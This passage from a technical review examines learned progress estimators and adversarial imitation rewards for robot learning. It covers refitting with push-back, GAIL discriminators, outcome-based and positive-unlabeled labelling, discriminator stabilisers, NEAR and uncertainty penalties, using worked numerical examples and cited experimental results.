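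That result depends on the settings. Using three dropout passes instead of five raised the average to 29.5 steps. Using ten rounds of initial training instead of two raised it to 33.5, which is longer than the demonstration. More training on expert frames may reduce their variance so much that few policy frames pass the test, though the paper does not investigate the cause.

On a real WidowX arm, the LfCD-GRIP policy picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy that imitated the joystick demonstrations took 100. Both policies learned in simulation, from measured positions instead of camera images, and the cube always started in one of three places. The trial shows that the faster behaviour transferred to a real arm, but it does not test the dropout method on real images. Imitation also copies the slowness of the demonstrations, so it is a weak baseline. The simulated task gives a more useful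 comparison, because the method with zero targets failed to learn it.

### Changing the labels

Żołna and colleagues remove successful rollouts only as a diagnostic test, because doing so requires knowing the true outcome of every attempt. Their practical remedy is to pair each rollout with an instruction the agent was not following, so an attempt to open the middle drawer becomes a negative example for "open the upper drawer". That label is almost always correct, whether or not the attempt succeeded. They also train a second classifier, the finish detector, to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones that stop early.

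This remedy needs no success signal, and it worked well on all three tasks in the table. It needs a set of different goals, so Żołna and colleagues suggest making a single task part of a larger family of tasks. The discriminator also never sees a failure paired with the instruction the agent was trying to follow, although supplying such failures is a main purpose of refitting. Random wrong instructions may be too easy to recognise. Robometer was trained with mismatched instructions and still confused two drawers of the same cabinet.

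*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains classifiers to separate successful attempts from failed ones, whoever made them. It also divides each task into stages. To open a cabinet door, for example, the robot has to grip the handle, open the door far enough and then keep it still. Simple tests of the simulator's state show which stage the robot has reached.

Each stage k has its own classifier, Dₖ. Attempts that get past the stage are its positive examples, and the others are its negatives. If an arm grips the handle and then loses it, the attempt still counts as a success for the gripping stage, so the progress in a failed attempt is not wasted. The reward is

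r = k + ⅓ · tanh(Dₖ(o)).

The tanh function keeps the classifier's contribution between −⅓ and ⅓, so any state in stage 2 has a reward of at least 1.67, and any state in stage 1 has a reward of at most 1.33. Classifier errors can mislead the policy within a stage, but they can't make the reward in an earlier stage higher than in a later one.

After training the classifiers, Mu and colleagues froze them and used the reward to train new policies from scratch on objects that had played no part in the reward's training:

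| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

On all three tasks, the frozen reward trained better policies than a reward equal to the stage number alone. On picking and faucet turning, it performed about as well as a reward written by hand by experts. All experiments were in simulation.

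Mu and colleagues also tried reusing a GAIL reward with the stage number added to it. In the initial training on the pick-and-place task, GAIL succeeded about as often as DrS, but its reward failed to train policies for the new objects. According to the theory of adversarial imitation, a discriminator that separates the expert from the policy has less to distinguish as the policy improves. DrS with only one stage also failed on the new objects, so labelling by outcome was not enough without the stage tests.

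Labels based on the final outcome can also be too coarse. *Motus2* (2026) gives each segment of a successful attempt a positive target equal to the segment's share of the time remaining. Segments of failed attempts by human operators get the same value with a minus sign. This stops a person's failure from counting as expert behaviour, but it also gives a good approach to the drawer handle a negative target if the person later drops the drawer's contents.

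### Treating rollouts as a mixture

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat the expert's attempts as known successes and the policy's rollouts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Their method needs an estimate of η, the share of successes in that mixture.

Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts are successes, but nobody knows which. The training loss first treats all 100 as failures. It then subtracts the loss that 40 expert successes would produce if they were labelled as failures. What remains is an estimate of the loss on the 60 real failures:

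(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(rollouts) − η · L(expert successes).

Here L is the average loss when the target is "failure". The subtraction works if the policy's successes resemble the expert's. A large neural network can make the right-hand side negative by memorising its training examples, so Xu and Denil put a lower limit on it.

When a classifier is trained with squared error until it fits completely, an ordinary discriminator gives an observation a score of a/(a + b), and the mixture method gives it ηa/b, where a and b are again how common the observation is among the expert frames and the rollout frames. Suppose all of the expert's attempts and half of the policy's end with an open drawer. The open drawer then scores 0.67 with the ordinary discriminator and 1 with the mixture method. If the policy always succeeds and η is 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1. A missed grasp that the expert never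 made scores zero under both methods.

A wrong η brings the problem back. If the true share is 0.5 but the designer sets η to 0.25, the open drawer scores only 0.5. Setting η to zero counts every rollout as a failure again. If the policy learns the task, the correct η also rises during training, from near zero towards 1.

Xu and Denil report large improvements over GAIL, including on robot tasks with camera images. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a broad comparison of design choices, found that a fixed η of 0.7 performed well on most tasks. But the mixture method brought little or no benefit on the four easiest tasks and did much better when the discriminator learned very slowly. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the method as a way to stop the discriminator from overfitting. Some of its benefit may therefore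 come from weaker discriminator training rather than better labels.

The mixture method does not solve the problem of the better route. An observation absent from the demonstrations has *a* = 0, so it scores zero even if every successful rollout passes through it.

### Weakening push-back as success rises

Two simpler remedies are to raise β towards 1 as the policy improves, or to stop push-back once the success rate is high enough. Ayalew and colleagues suggest varying β in future work but do not test it. No published work appears to test push-back that weakens with success.

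For a frame with nine times as much weight in the rollouts as in the expert videos, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the resting score from 0.53 to 0.92 of its label. But failures also keep more of their score. After ten complete refits, a missed grasp that only the policy produces keeps 90% of its original score instead of 35%. If the policy discovers an exploit late in training, such weak push-back will do little to remove it.

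Two related results offer some support. In DrS, Mu and colleagues stop training a stage's classifier once the success rate for that stage is high, and report that this makes the learned reward more robust. LfCD-GRIP replaces zero targets with filled-in labels as training goes on, and it failed on the picking task when it used those labels from the start. Neither result tests weaker push-back directly, because LfCD-GRIP's schedule depends on how long training has run instead of the success rate, and DrS labels attempts by outcome.

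Żołna and colleagues describe two earlier heuristics that use the discriminator's own scores to avoid false negatives. One ends an attempt that is going well before it can add many successful frames to the training data, and the other leaves the highest-scoring states out of the negative examples. Neither needs a success signal, but both could be dangerous with a progress estimator. If the estimator scores a missed grasp at 0.8, leaving out high-scoring frames would exempt the frame that most needs correcting by push-back.

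### Where a success signal could come from

Most of these remedies require information about when or how often the policy succeeds. DrS and the removal of successful rollouts require the outcome of every attempt, while the mixture method and weaker push-back require at least a rough success rate. Researchers adopted progress estimators partly to train robots without a hand-built reward, so this requirement weakens the case for using them.

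Writing tests for success can take much less work than writing a reward for every step. Mu and colleagues compare the two for opening a cabinet door. The hand-written reward had more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable settings, and its designers spent more than a month on it. The tests for whether the robot had completed each stage took seven lines. The robot needs these tests only during training, and a simulator can easily supply them. For a real arm, Mu and colleagues suggest touch sensors or object tracking, though they did not test either.

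Measuring a success rate takes even less work, because a person can estimate it from a sample. Checking 20 attempts gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. That estimate may be precise enough to decide when to weaken push-back, but it would not show which rollouts in the replay buffer succeeded.

Progress scores can help even when a success signal is available. In *ReWiND*, policies trained with only a success bonus stayed near zero on the simulated tasks, but adding progress scores let them learn. *SRPO* (2025) also starts from a success signal at the end of each attempt. It converts each attempt into a numerical summary, groups the summaries of successful attempts, and gives a failed attempt more reward the closer its summary is to one of those groups. Successful attempts therefore serve as examples to approach rather than behaviour to discourage.

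Another option is to have a model judge the attempts. *SEAgent* (2025) does this for an agent that operates computer programs. Its judge reviews the whole attempt and looks for the first mistake. Actions before the mistake get positive labels, and the mistake itself gets a negative one. In a successful attempt, actions get positive labels until any redundant steps begin. Useful actions in a failed attempt can therefore still get credit, which they would not if the attempt were labeled only by its outcome.

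But the judge is a learned model and can make systematic errors. On Luo and colleagues' drawer task, for example, wrong-drawer failures passed Robometer's success threshold more often than real successes did. If an engineer used that threshold to choose which rollouts to exempt from push-back, most of the wrong-drawer failures would go uncorrected, and about a quarter of the successes would still lose part of their scores.

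## Does a refitted estimator share the instabilities of adversarial imitation learning?

A refitted progress estimator shares some of these instabilities, because training it to give the policy's frames low scores makes it partly a discriminator. If the target score for those frames is zero, then after a complete refit the estimator's score equals the output of an ideal discriminator multiplied by the progress label.

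### The discriminator inside the estimator

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The discriminator D receives a state and an action, together written x, and estimates the probability that the expert produced them. The policy π tries to produce behaviour that D mistakes for the expert's. Both work on one objective, which D maximises and π minimises:

E_expert[log D(x)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(x))] − λH(π).

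E stands for an average, H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets the weight of that term. (The original paper defines D as the probability that the policy produced x, so D and 1 − D change places there.)

In each iteration, the algorithm collects rollouts, updates the discriminator once, and then updates the policy once with the discriminator's output as the reward. It limits the size of the policy update so that a noisy reward doesn't change the policy too much.

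Let a and b again be how common x is in the expert's data and in the policy's. The part of the objective that depends on D(x) is then a·log D + b·log(1 − D). Its slope, a/D − b/(1 − D), is zero at

D = a / (a + b).

If D takes this value everywhere and λ is zero, the policy's remaining objective is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence is smallest when the policy behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes.

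Progress estimators usually score images without using the actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) also removes the actions from GAIL by giving the discriminator two successive states. It is the adversarial method most similar to a refitted progress estimator.

Regressing the policy's frames to zero makes the score settle at a·y/(a + b), which is y times the ideal discriminator's output. If every expert frame had the label 1, the estimator would be a discriminator trained with squared error.

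The label y makes the estimator rank states by progress. When the policy matches the expert, GAIL's discriminator gives a half-open drawer and an open one the same score of 0.5, whereas the estimator gives them 0.25 and 0.50. The estimator's reward still favors finishing the task, so the policy doesn't settle at an exact match with the expert.

Suppose the expert spends half its time with the drawer half open and half with it fully open, and the policy can divide its time freely between the two. Under a level reward with a target of zero, the policy spends more and more time with the drawer fully open, which lowers that state's score. When this share reaches five sixths, both states score 0.375. The reward then favors neither state, as GAIL's would, but the policy has usefully learned to keep the drawer fully open for more of the time than the expert does.

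With push-back at β = 0.9, each rollout frame has only a tenth of that effect. In the same example, the open drawer then scores 0.83 even if the policy spends all its time there, and the half-open drawer scores 0.50, so finishing still scores higher. On frames that only the policy produces, a β near 1 only delays the score that a discriminator would give.

### Discriminators that separate too well

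If the expert's and the policy's data never overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly. Its output is then near zero for all the policy's attempts, whether they nearly succeeded or achieved nothing. With a constant reward, the policy has no direction in which to improve. If the reward is log D, the reward also becomes very negative.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* using Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a widely used adversarial method for teaching simulated humanoids to move. They paused the training of a walking policy at three points and retrained the discriminator to distinguish the policy's motions from the expert's. Each time, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates, and its output for the policy's motions quickly fell to zero.

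In normal training, the policy changes before the discriminator can perfectly separate the policy's behavior from the expert's. Diwan and colleagues suggest that these changing inputs may prevent perfect separation, though they acknowledge that nobody fully understands why adversarial methods work as well as they do. The original GAIL experiments also show that separation need not make training fail. On simulated locomotion tasks such as walking and hopping, GAIL's policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

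The problem also arises with a target of zero. A network that can separate the policy's frames from the expert's can fit the expert labels exactly and score every policy frame at zero. The reward then becomes flat, though it can't become hugely negative because progress scores can't go below zero.

Push-back delays the flattening of scores but doesn't prevent it. Two failures that start with scores of 0.80 and 0.40 are only 0.002 apart after fifty complete refits, so random error in the network could easily hide which one should score higher. Similarity between frames can keep scores from going flat, as in the four-room grid tested by Lee and colleagues (2021), but the inputs there were simple positions. Camera images contain far more detail that a network can use to tell the two sources apart.

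A progress estimator that has already learned from expert videos has an advantage over an untrained discriminator, because it gives sensible scores from the first update, at least near the expert's behaviour. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* first trained policies to copy the expert's actions, but their performance usually dropped quickly once adversarial training began. The paper attributes this drop to the untrained discriminator and critic. With a progress estimator, the critic may still start untrained.

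### A cycle between two dead ends

Each network in an adversarial method trains against the other's latest version, so the two can cycle. The policy moves to states where the score is high, refitting lowers the score there, and the policy moves on. If later refitting lets the score in the earlier states rise again, the policy can return to them.

Suppose a robot arm can reach two dead ends. In A, the gripper is jammed against the cabinet, and in B it has closed on nothing. On camera, A looks just like an expert frame labeled 0.8, and B looks like one labeled 0.7. Each refit uses a target of zero for the rollout frames and runs to completion. Each expert frame has a weight of 1, and the rollouts have a total weight of 1, split between A and B by their share of the buffer. After each refit, the policy moves entirely to the dead end with the higher score.

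| Round | A, latest rollouts only | B, latest rollouts only | A, all rollouts kept | B, all rollouts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the buffer keeps only the latest rollouts, A's negatives disappear as soon as the policy moves to B. The expert label then raises A's score back to 0.80, the policy returns to A, and the cycle repeats for as long as training continues. If the buffer keeps all rollouts, the swings shrink and both scores approach 0.50.

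The difference matters if there is a third state that the policy hasn't visited, which represents real progress and is accurately scored at 0.60. With the short buffer, one of the dead ends always scores at least 0.70, so the policy never tries the third state. With the full buffer, both dead ends have fallen below 0.60 by the third round, so the policy tries the third state. Frames from that state then become negatives, which lowers its score to 0.45 and sends the policy back to A. Keeping older negatives leads the policy to try the better state, but it doesn't prevent frames that show real progress from being labeled as negatives.

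With push-back at β = 0.9 and the same weights, A's score instead falls towards 0.73 and never drops below B's 0.70, so the policy stays in A and there is no cycle. If the rollouts have nine times as much weight, A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and then to 0.67, and the policy switches to B after two rounds instead of one. With a short buffer, the cycle then repeats every three rounds.

The example depends on several assumptions:

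- **Resemblance.** The expert labels can restore A's score only because A looks like an expert frame. If the estimator could separate them, A's score would stay low after the policy left, unless later updates happened to raise it.
- **Complete refits.** Small updates would make the swings smaller and slower.
- **Sudden moves.** A real policy shifts its behaviour gradually and may visit both dead ends at once, which dampens the cycle.
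- **Short memory.** The buffer has to discard A's frames before the policy comes back.

Evidence of such cycles in real training is indirect. Diwan and colleagues show an AMP policy that learned to walk in the required style, got worse after about 16 million samples, and fluctuated throughout training. They also held a policy fixed while the discriminator kept training, and found that the policy's rewards varied widely. The rewards varied less when the policy had trained for longer beforehand. Differences between rollouts may explain part of the variation, and neither result shows a policy returning to a failure it had abandoned.

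No one appears to have published a test for these cycles in progress estimators. Researchers could run one with little effort by saving frames from early failures, scoring those frames again after every refit, and checking whether the scores recover before the same failures return.

### Irrelevant visual cues

A discriminator only has to separate the expert's data from the policy's, so it can use any difference between them, including irrelevant ones such as the background. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) explains why this gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the discriminator can also recognise the policy by its clumsy movements. As those movements become more like the expert's, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences. The paper finds that GAIL discriminators do this in practice and that it lowers task performance. The risk is greatest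 with few demonstrations and with camera images, which contain many accidental differences.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how a discriminator that relies on the expert's incidental features may lead the policy to settle into states that share those features but don't amount to meaningful behaviour. The paper proposes a penalty meant to keep the discriminator from using features whose connection with the expert doesn't hold in general.

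This instability carries over whenever refitting labels frames by who produced them. Progress labels only partly prevent it. If a lamp appears in every rollout and in no expert video, it can't help the estimator tell an early expert frame from a late one, so the estimator still has to learn from the arm and the drawer. But it can fit both the expert and the rollout targets by scoring progress normally when the lamp is absent and giving zero when it is present. It would then be very accurate on held-out expert videos, but its scores for the policy would be useless because they would all be zero.

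The published tests of push-back were unlikely to expose this problem, because Ayalew and colleagues refitted their estimator with expert rollouts from the same simulator as the policy's, which leaves few incidental differences between them. If they had also refitted it for their real robot, with the kitchen videos as expert data, a visible human hand or metal gripper would have been enough to distinguish the expert videos from the robot's.

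### Survival bias

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced another failure to the sign of the reward. A common GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so a longer attempt collects more reward even if the agent does nothing useful. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent can get a higher total by ending the attempt early.

Their example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the attempt ends. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so the ideal discriminator gives it 0.5. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the second policy's, so it gets 2/3. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so that step gets 0.

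With −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99, the loop earns 2.44 in total and the expert's route 1.78. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as wrong, but a reward of zero isn't enough to discourage it.

In a second test, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input instead of training it, then trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. The policy reached about a third of the expert's performance without using any demonstrations, because each attempt ended when the robot fell, so staying upright earned it more of the constant reward. The positive reward hindered learning on two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, and the arm failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations.

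Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the attempt has ended. The discriminator receives an extra input that marks this state, so it can learn whether the expert's attempts also end there. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* confirmed the effect on tasks where longer attempts were associated with better behaviour. The positive reward had a large advantage on these tasks, which disappeared when the remedy was applied.

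The level reward gives progress estimators a survival bias, as in the earlier example of waiting at a score of 0.8. A frozen estimator has this bias too, because refitting doesn't cause it.

The reward of Yang and colleagues has the opposite bias, because log p is never positive and, early in training, the classifier mostly lowers the reward further. If an arm could end the attempt by dropping the object, it might learn to do so.

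Learning a reward for the state after an episode ends would be harder with a refitted estimator. If the policy's finished attempts count as negatives, refitting also lowers the score of the state that follows success.

### Methods for stabilising the discriminator

Most stabilisers limit how sharply a discriminator can separate the two sources. A gradient penalty raises the loss when the discriminator's output changes too steeply with its input. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer of the network so that it can't magnify differences between inputs. An information bottleneck adds noise inside the network and penalises it for passing on unnecessary detail. Dropout and weight decay, standard methods for preventing a network from memorising its data, can serve the same purpose.

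*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* is the largest comparison, with more than 500,000 trained agents. It drew settings at random and measured how well the best 5% performed on ten simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Spectral normalisation did best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay close behind. The comparison did not include an information bottleneck.

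Stabilisers made little difference on the four easiest tasks but mattered more on the harder tasks and with human demonstrations, whose quirks seem easier to memorise than those of a trained policy. This is relevant to push-back, which Ayalew and colleagues did not test with human demonstrations.

Slowing the discriminator also helped. Without a stabiliser inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Push-back with β near 1 similarly slows the estimator, but only on the policy's frames.

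The results from the best 5% of settings show what careful tuning can achieve, but they are little evidence of how often an untuned run fails. The discriminators received measurements of the robot's state, and the ranking could change with camera images, where irrelevant cues are more common.

More recent evidence is weaker. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) found that spectral normalisation seemed to make training more stable and improve performance, and that weight regularisation seemed to help in its real-robot experiment. It did not rigorously test either effect for statistical significance.

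Including older negatives trains the discriminator on the policy's past behavior as well as its current behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues trained their discriminator on a replay buffer of everything the policy had done. In theory, each old frame needs a correction for how likely the current policy is to produce it, but the method worked well without one. The large comparison also found that the biggest buffers worked best.

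A large buffer damps cycles and also reduces the share of false negatives while the policy improves. If success rises steadily from 0% to 100%, a buffer that keeps every attempt ends up half successes, whereas nearly all of the latest attempts are successes. But a large buffer also makes the estimator slower to respond to new exploits. A missed grasp that the policy first exploits in the last of 100 equally long rounds makes up at most 1% of the negatives. Giving it a target of zero initially only halves its score if it resembles an equally rare expert frame, and lowers the score by a tenth if the expert frame is nine times as common.

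No published work appears to test gradient penalties, spectral normalisation or an information bottleneck on a refitted progress estimator. Their effect is hard to predict, because a refitted estimator sometimes has to give very different scores to states that look alike. Suppose a successful grasp scores 0.6, a missed grasp looks almost the same, and the stabiliser limits the difference between their scores to 0.1. The missed grasp then can't score below 0.5 unless the successful one scores lower too. The stabiliser would keep the reward from going flat, but it would also let the agent keep exploiting missed grasps for reward.

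Researchers have tried or suggested other ways to restrain progress estimators, such as the wide prior in *ProgAgent* and the early stopping mentioned by Lee and colleagues (2021). The most interesting recent variant is *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which refits both a discriminator and an estimator of the distance, in time steps, to the expert's behaviour.

Their distance is zero for expert states, and training pushes it up for the policy's states, much as push-back lowers a score. But a limit applies to successive states in a rollout:

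p(oₜ) ≤ p(oₜ₊₁) + ζ,

where p is the distance and ζ is the cost of one step. If the policy reaches an expert state ten steps after some frame, that frame's distance can be at most 10ζ, even if the expert never produced it. A jammed gripper that never gets back to an expert state has no such limit, and training can push its distance to the maximum. The rule therefore separates useful detours from dead ends without a success signal. In practice, it is a strong penalty and not a strict limit.

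The policy's reward is the discriminator's output plus a weighted reduction in distance. Liu and Zhang also treat policy states as expert states if the discriminator is confident enough about them. This keeps some successes from being treated as non-expert states, but if the discriminator confidently mistakes a missed grasp for an expert state, the policy would be rewarded for returning to it. The discriminator's part of the reward is never negative, so it can still favour longer attempts.

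The method averaged an 81.2% success rate across navigation and manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points higher than the best competing method on each task. Its discriminator also learned from demonstrations of related tasks, so these results do not isolate the effect of the limit on successive states.

### Avoiding the adversarial game

In NEAR, Diwan and colleagues instead train the reward before the policy, without using the policy's attempts. They add different amounts of random noise to copies of the expert's motions and use these to train a network to estimate how far a motion is from the expert's. The network learns an "energy", which serves as the reward, with its sign chosen so that motions closer to the expert's get higher values.

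The noise is meant to solve a frozen estimator's problem with unfamiliar states. With enough noise, the training data cover even the motions of an untrained policy, so the reward for those motions doesn't depend on extrapolation. Large amounts of noise also blur the target, so NEAR starts with the blurriest version of the reward, switches to sharper ones as the policy improves, and switches back if the policy gets worse.

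Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six humanoid motions, with five training runs for each. The table shows the average error in the body's pose, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Motion | Expert recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 m | 0.51 ± 0.07 m |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 m | 0.65 ± 0.01 m |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 m | 0.32 ± 0.01 m |
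| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 m | 0.82 ± 0.09 m |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 m | 0.41 ± 0.01 m |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 m | 0.58 ± 0.10 m |

NEAR was about as accurate as AMP on walking and running and less accurate on the other four motions, especially those with a single recording. On a measure of smoothness, NEAR was closer than AMP to the expert on four of the six motions. When the researchers added a reward for running to a target, NEAR's policies averaged a task reward of 1.74, compared with −0.15 for AMP's.

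Most surprisingly, NEAR's final pose error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions. If the adversarial game were the main source of instability, NEAR's policies should have been more consistent, because its reward was learned in advance. AMP may still fluctuate more within a run. Its discriminator also had a gradient penalty, so NEAR was compared with a stabilised adversarial method.

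Some of NEAR's variation may come from switching between versions of the reward. Diwan and colleagues report that the policy's return often dropped at a switch, and acknowledge that switching makes the reward non-stationary again. When they kept one version throughout, the error was almost the same for walking (0.49 m) and running (0.62 m), but rose to 1.38 m for the crane pose. The variation did not shrink on any of the three motions, so switching can't explain all of it.

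NEAR's reward measures resemblance to the expert and doesn't rank states by progress. The noise it uses also suits measured joint positions better than images. Adding random noise to a picture of a successful grasp gives a grainy picture of the same success, but a progress estimator needs to learn about missed grasps.

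## Can uncertainty penalties replace refitting?

The evidence so far suggests that uncertainty penalties can't replace refitting. In two projects, researchers switched off refitting but kept an uncertainty penalty. When Lee and colleagues (2021) froze their estimator, the policy failed to learn the block task. When Ayalew and colleagues removed push-back, their form of refitting, their policies still learned to open a drawer but did worse at opening a door and using a hammer. A penalty lowers the reward where the scores look unreliable, so it doesn't protect against wrong scores that look reliable.

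### Noisy labels and missing data

A score can be uncertain because the labels conflict or because the training data contain nothing similar. Suppose the gripper is resting on the drawer handle. This frame has the label 0.4 in half the expert videos and 0.6 in the other half, because some experts took longer to reach the handle. A single network can learn to predict a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. More videos of the same kind would not make the curve narrower.

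If the gripper hangs upside down above the cabinet, a position that no expert video shows, the network still returns a curve. But no training example determined the curve's mean or width, so a narrow curve doesn't mean the error is small. More data would help in this case.

The usual way to detect missing data is an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same examples but start from different random weights. Training forces their scores together on familiar images and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Five networks might score the upside-down gripper at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.2. If each network also predicts a curve, the total variance is

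(average of the predicted variances) + (variance of the predicted means).

The networks' average predicted variance measures noise in the labels. The variance of the networks' mean predictions, or disagreement, only approximates the effect of missing data, because networks trained on the same data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Subtracting the spread

The standard disagreement penalty gives the policy

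mean score − λ × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ensemble and λ sets the degree of caution. For example, five networks might score a missed grasp at 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 1.00, which gives a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.20. A successful grasp has a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.02. Without a penalty, the missed grasp earns more. At λ = 1, it earns 0.50 and the successful grasp earns 0.58. Any λ above about 0.56 reverses the ranking.

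The reversal is correct in this example, but the arithmetic would produce the same reversal if the higher-scoring state were a valid way of opening the drawer that the expert never used.

Lee and colleagues subtract λ times the spread from a difference reward at every step. The changes in score cancel along the attempt, as before, but the penalties add up. In their block task, the demonstrations average 33 steps, so the label rises from about 0.18 to 1, a gain of 0.82. If the spread were 0.2 throughout an attempt of that length, the penalties would total 6.6λ:

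| λ | Total penalty | Share of the gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.066 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.0066 | 0.8% |

Lee and colleagues tested these three values as well as 0.0001 and zero, and 0.001 worked best. They explain that larger values kept the policy from exploring and smaller ones let it exploit uncertain scores. The table supports their explanation for the larger values, but the best setting seems too small to prevent much exploitation. At a spread of 0.2, a missed grasp that the ensemble overrates by 0.3 would have to last 1,500 steps before the penalty cancelled the false reward. Results on this task also varied widely between training runs, so small differences between settings are hard to trust.

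Averaged over four tasks, the difference reward beat an ordinary discriminator by 66.7 percentage points without the penalty and by 68.7 with it. For the level reward, the gains were 25.8 and 26.4 points. The paper calls the penalty especially important for progress estimators, but adding it increased these average gains by at most two points.

The penalty appeared to help the discriminator more, raising its average success by 18.4 points. However, an ensemble of discriminators alone raised it by 19.6 points, so averaging could account for the whole gain. The paper also reports that this ensemble trails the full method by 39.7 points, but its other figures imply 49.1, so a difference of one or two points means little.

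The agent succeeded at the block task about 75% of the time with refitting but failed without it, even though the ensemble and its penalty stayed in place. This is the most direct evidence against replacing refitting with a penalty, but Lee and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 for an estimator that they were also refitting. A frozen ensemble might need a much larger penalty, which they did not test.

### A penalty on the width of one curve

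Ayalew and colleagues avoid the cost of an ensemble by using the curve that their single network predicts. Their reward is

μ − 0.4H, with H = ln σ + 1.42.

Here μ is the predicted progress, σ is the predicted standard deviation, and H is the entropy of the curve, a measure of its width that can be negative. The table shows what this term adds to the progress score:

| Predicted standard deviation | Added to the score |
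|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1.27 |
| 0.1 | +0.35 |
| 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.57 |

Each tenfold rise in the standard deviation lowers the reward by 0.4 × ln 10, or 0.92, which is nearly the whole range of progress from 0 to 1. An arm that has not moved, with a progress of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, receives a reward of 1.27. An arm that has almost opened the drawer, with a progress of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.1, receives 1.25. Because this is a level reward, the policy collects the bonus for a low standard deviation at every step, whether or not it makes progress.

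So large a term needs to measure the right thing. During training, the network's curve has to match a target curve whose width depends on the length of the video clip. For a 100-frame clip, the target's standard deviation is about 0.01. If the same image appears with several different labels, the best fit is

σ² = (target width)² + (variance of the labels).

The predicted width therefore measures label noise plus a constant. Nothing in the loss makes the curve wide on unfamiliar images. When Ayalew and colleagues trained on kitchen videos, they included distractor images from unrelated videos, but they gave those a target mean of −1 instead of a wider curve.

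Push-back could even make the penalty favour a failure over the expert's behaviour. In the earlier example, a frame with an expert label of 0.6 is equally common in both sources, and its score settles at about 0.55. The expert target is then 0.60 and the rollout target 0.49, so a curve that covers both needs a standard deviation of about 0.055. With that spread, the uncertainty term adds 0.59, and the frame earns 0.55 + 0.59 = 1.14. A missed grasp that only the policy produces has no conflicting labels, so its standard deviation can stay at 0.01, and the uncertainty term adds 1.27. After ten complete refits its score has fallen to 0.28, but it earns 0.28 + 1.27 = 1.55. Even with a score of zero, it would earn 1.27, which is still more than the expert's frame.

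This calculation assumes that every refit runs to completion, but the real algorithm makes small updates. The policies did learn several of the tasks, so the effect can't have been this strong throughout. Plotting the predicted widths for expert frames, successful rollouts and failures during training would be enough to check this.

The penalty's contribution is unknown because Ayalew and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0.4 in all their experiments. The only ablation in their supplement varies the push-back factor β.

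### Two estimates from one model

Ensembles take a lot of compute to train when the estimator is large. Tan and colleagues trained the bigger version of their model for about 14 days on 128 GPUs, so training five copies would take about ten weeks on the same machines. Their optional consistency check instead compares two progress estimates from a single model. The estimate F measures progress forward from the start image, and B measures it backward from the goal image. They observe that F and B tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones.

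The check divides the gap by the average of the two estimates:

Δ = |F − B| / [(F + B)/2].

Estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 differ by 0.4 and average 0.6, so Δ is 0.67. The gap determines a weight, w = e^(−αΔ²), where α controls how sensitive the check is. In the simulated experiments α was 20, which gives these estimates a weight of about 0.0001. The running score then changes by

(w/2) × (average estimate − previous score + estimated change since the last image).

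If the previous score was 0.50 and the estimated change is 0.05, full weight would raise the score to 0.575, while a weight of 0.0001 would leave it at 0.50. The check holds the score in place when the estimate is uncertain, whereas a disagreement penalty subtracts for uncertainty. The policy therefore gains or loses almost nothing by entering a doubtful state. The check can also stop a doubtful jump to 0.97 from triggering the reward for completing the task.

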